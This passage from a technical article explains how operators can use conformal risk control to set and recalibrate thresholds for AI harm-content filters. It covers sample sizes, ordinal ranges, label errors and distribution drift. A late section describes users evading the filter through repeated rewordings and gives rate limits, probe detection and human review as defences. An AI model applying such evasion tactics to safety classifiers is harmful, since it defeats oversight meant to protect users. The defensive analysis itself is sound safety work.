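With 199 severe messages and a limit of 5%, (misses + 1) / 200 must be at most 0.05, so the filter can miss at most nine. The operator sets the cutoff at the tenth-lowest score, which leaves nine messages below it.

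This works because a new severe message from the same source as the 199 is equally likely to have any rank when all 200 are ordered by score. The filter misses it only if it is among the ten lowest, which has a probability of 10/200, or 5%. This is true however accurate the classifier is.

The size of the sample determines how many misses the rule allows:

| Severe messages | Misses allowed, 5% limit | Misses allowed, 1% limit |
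|---|---|---|
| 10 | No useful cutoff | No useful cutoff |
| 19 | 0 | No useful cutoff |
| 50 | 1 | No useful cutoff |
| 99 | 4 | 0 |
| 199 | 9 | 1 |
| 999 | 49 | 9 |

With 18 severe messages and no misses, the formula gives 1/19, or 5.3%, which is over the 5% limit. Meeting that limit with fewer than 19 severe messages therefore requires blocking everything.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of growths in the gut. They used 1,000 labelled images to set a 10% limit on the share of each growth that the software missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the software missed an average of 9.87%.

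*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which applies the method to the actions of AI agents, limits the share of all items that are harmful and get through. If 2% of a platform's messages are severe, a filter that allowed everything would meet a 5% limit of this kind. The operator can avoid this by limiting the share of severe messages that get through. The paper also sets a separate limit for each type of item and pools types with too few examples, which would be a sensible way to handle rare categories of harm.

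A limit on misses doesn't restrict over-blocking. A classifier with random scores would meet the 5% limit by blocking about 95% of all traffic, so the operator also has to check how much harmless content the cutoff blocks. The basic method can't control a combined measure of misses and wrong blocks, because it requires an error measure that never rises as the filter becomes stricter. The combined measure falls at first and then rises as wrong blocks accumulate. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to such measures.

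### An average guarantee and a stronger one

The 5% is an average over all the samples the operator might have drawn, but an operator has only one (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). With 199 severe messages, the cutoff's true miss rate will usually be between 2.4% and 8.4%, and it will exceed 5% a little less than half the time.

An operator who wants to be 95% sure that the true miss rate is at most 5% has to allow fewer misses. Calculated with binomial probabilities, which describe how many misses to expect from a given miss rate, the number allowed falls from nine to four, and the minimum sample rises from 19 severe messages to 59. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives a simpler formula for this kind of guarantee, but with a 5% limit the formula would require about 740 severe messages and no misses.

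*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) uses a binomial bound to certify the safety of a chatbot's responses. But it defines the risk of a response as one minus the guard model's probability that the response is safe, so if the guard model is wrong about a type of harm, the certificate is wrong too.

### Ranges of levels

Conformal methods can also return a range of plausible severity levels for each message, such as "low to medium". A filter could then allow a message if the whole range is below the cutoff, block it if the whole range is at or above the cutoff, and send it to a reviewer otherwise.

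*Conformal Risk Control for Ordinal Classification* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2024) presents two versions of conformal risk control for ordered levels. One gives errors at some levels more weight than others, and the other measures how far the true level is from the predicted range. Xu, Guo and Wei tested both on simulated data with ten levels, photographs of faces sorted into 20 age groups, and eye scans graded from 0 to 4 for diabetic retinopathy. In one test on the eye scans, errors on the two most severe grades counted double. With limits of 0.02, 0.08 and 0.14, the average losses were 0.0199, 0.0801 and 0.1401. Giving severe grades more weight moved the ranges towards the severe end and, in the simulated data, also widened them.

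Haas and colleagues built ranges with the ranked probability score. A level stays in the range if the score would be low enough were it the true level. They compared this with several methods, including the one in *Provably Minimum-Length Conformal Prediction Sets for Ordinal Classification* (2025), which looks for the shortest range that meets the target. The image datasets were breast tissue (BACH), eye scans (RetinaMNIST) and faces sorted by age (FGNet). These results are for ranges that should contain the true level 95% of the time:

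| Dataset | Levels | Average width, ranked probability score | Average width, shortest range | Distance when wrong, ranked probability score | Distance when wrong, shortest range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACH | 4 | 2.86 | 1.98 | 1.06 | 1.87 |
| RetinaMNIST | 5 | 3.80 | 3.48 | 1.12 | 1.39 |
| FGNet | 6 | 2.58 | 3.19 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both methods were within half a percentage point of 95% on every dataset. On the two medical datasets, the ranked probability score gave wider ranges, but when a range missed the true level, it missed by less. This is a reasonable trade for a harm filter, because mistaking high harm for medium is usually less serious than mistaking it for safe.

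But the ranges are often too wide to be useful. On RetinaMNIST, where the underlying classifier was right only about half the time, they covered nearly four of the five levels. A filter with ranges this wide would send most messages to reviewers. None of these tests used harm ratings, so the ranges in content moderation could be much wider or narrower.

The 95% also applies to all items together. If 2% of messages are severe, a method could leave out the true level of every severe message and still reach 95% by including it for about 97% of the rest. An operator mainly worried about severe content should calibrate on severe messages alone, as in the four steps above.

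### Errors in the calibration data

Conformal guarantees cover errors measured against the labels, which may be wrong. In a question-answering test, Angelopoulos and colleagues note that correct answers can score lower for not matching the reference answer, and they treat this as part of the task's randomness. In moderation, the more dangerous mistake is labelling a severe message as mild, because that message never enters the calibration set. Suppose raters recognize 90% of severe messages, and the filter misses 5% of those and half of the subtle ones that raters overlook. The true miss rate is then 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.5%.

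The way an operator finds severe messages can cause a similar error. If all 199 come from content that the filter already blocked, they all have high scores, and the new cutoff will be too high. Random sampling avoids this, but if one message in 200 is severe, finding 199 severe messages means labelling about 40,000 messages, which would take roughly 440 hours at FlexBench's faster rate.

The operator can label fewer messages by labelling most of the high-scoring ones and only a small random share of the low-scoring ones. If the operator labels one in 100 low-scoring messages, each severe message found in that sample has to count as 100. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a weighted version of their rule that can handle this, but a few heavily weighted messages may then determine the cutoff.

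### Drift and adaptive users

The ranking argument also requires exchangeability, meaning the new message is as likely as any calibration message to have a given rank. This fails if the traffic changes after the operator sets the cutoff. Angelopoulos and colleagues derive a worst-case limit on misses under such changes, but it adds up the differences between the new message's source and each calibration message's source. With 199 calibration messages and a difference of 0.1% for each, the limit rises from 5% to nearly 25%.

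Several methods try to adapt to change. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) gives more weight to the calibration examples most relevant to the new one, such as recent ones. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) deals with changes in the mix of groups, which might happen if a platform gained many users who speak another language. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) uses the classifier's own predictions as labels for new data. In tests on images, this recovered some of the lost accuracy but made the prediction sets larger. This method is risky for a harm filter, because a classifier that doesn't recognize a new kind of threat will label it safe.

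The filter also has to stay the same. The guarantee in *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) holds only if the model is fixed before calibration. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) examines which guarantees still hold when a model's settings change after calibration. Ding and colleagues ran FlexGuard with a setting that adds randomness to its output, so the same message can get different scores on different runs. An operator who calibrated with that setting and then turned the randomness off would need to calibrate again.

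Users trying to get around the filter are a harder problem because they change their messages in response to it. If each rewording of a message independently has a 5% chance of getting through, someone who tries 20 rewordings has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest counting a calibration message as missed if any of a chosen set of variations would get through. This protects only against the chosen variations. Ding and colleagues recommend limiting how often users can send requests, watching for systematic attempts to find the cutoff, and having people check borderline cases.

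Operators should choose the cutoff again after any change to the model, its prompt or the policy. Between changes, they can watch the share of traffic that the filter blocks, which requires no labels. A sudden drop may mean that people have found a way around the filter or that there is less harmful content. To find out which, operators have to label a fresh random sample that includes messages the filter allowed. If the true miss rate is still 5%, there is less than a 3% chance of finding ten or more misses among 100 new severe messages, so that result is a good reason to recalibrate.
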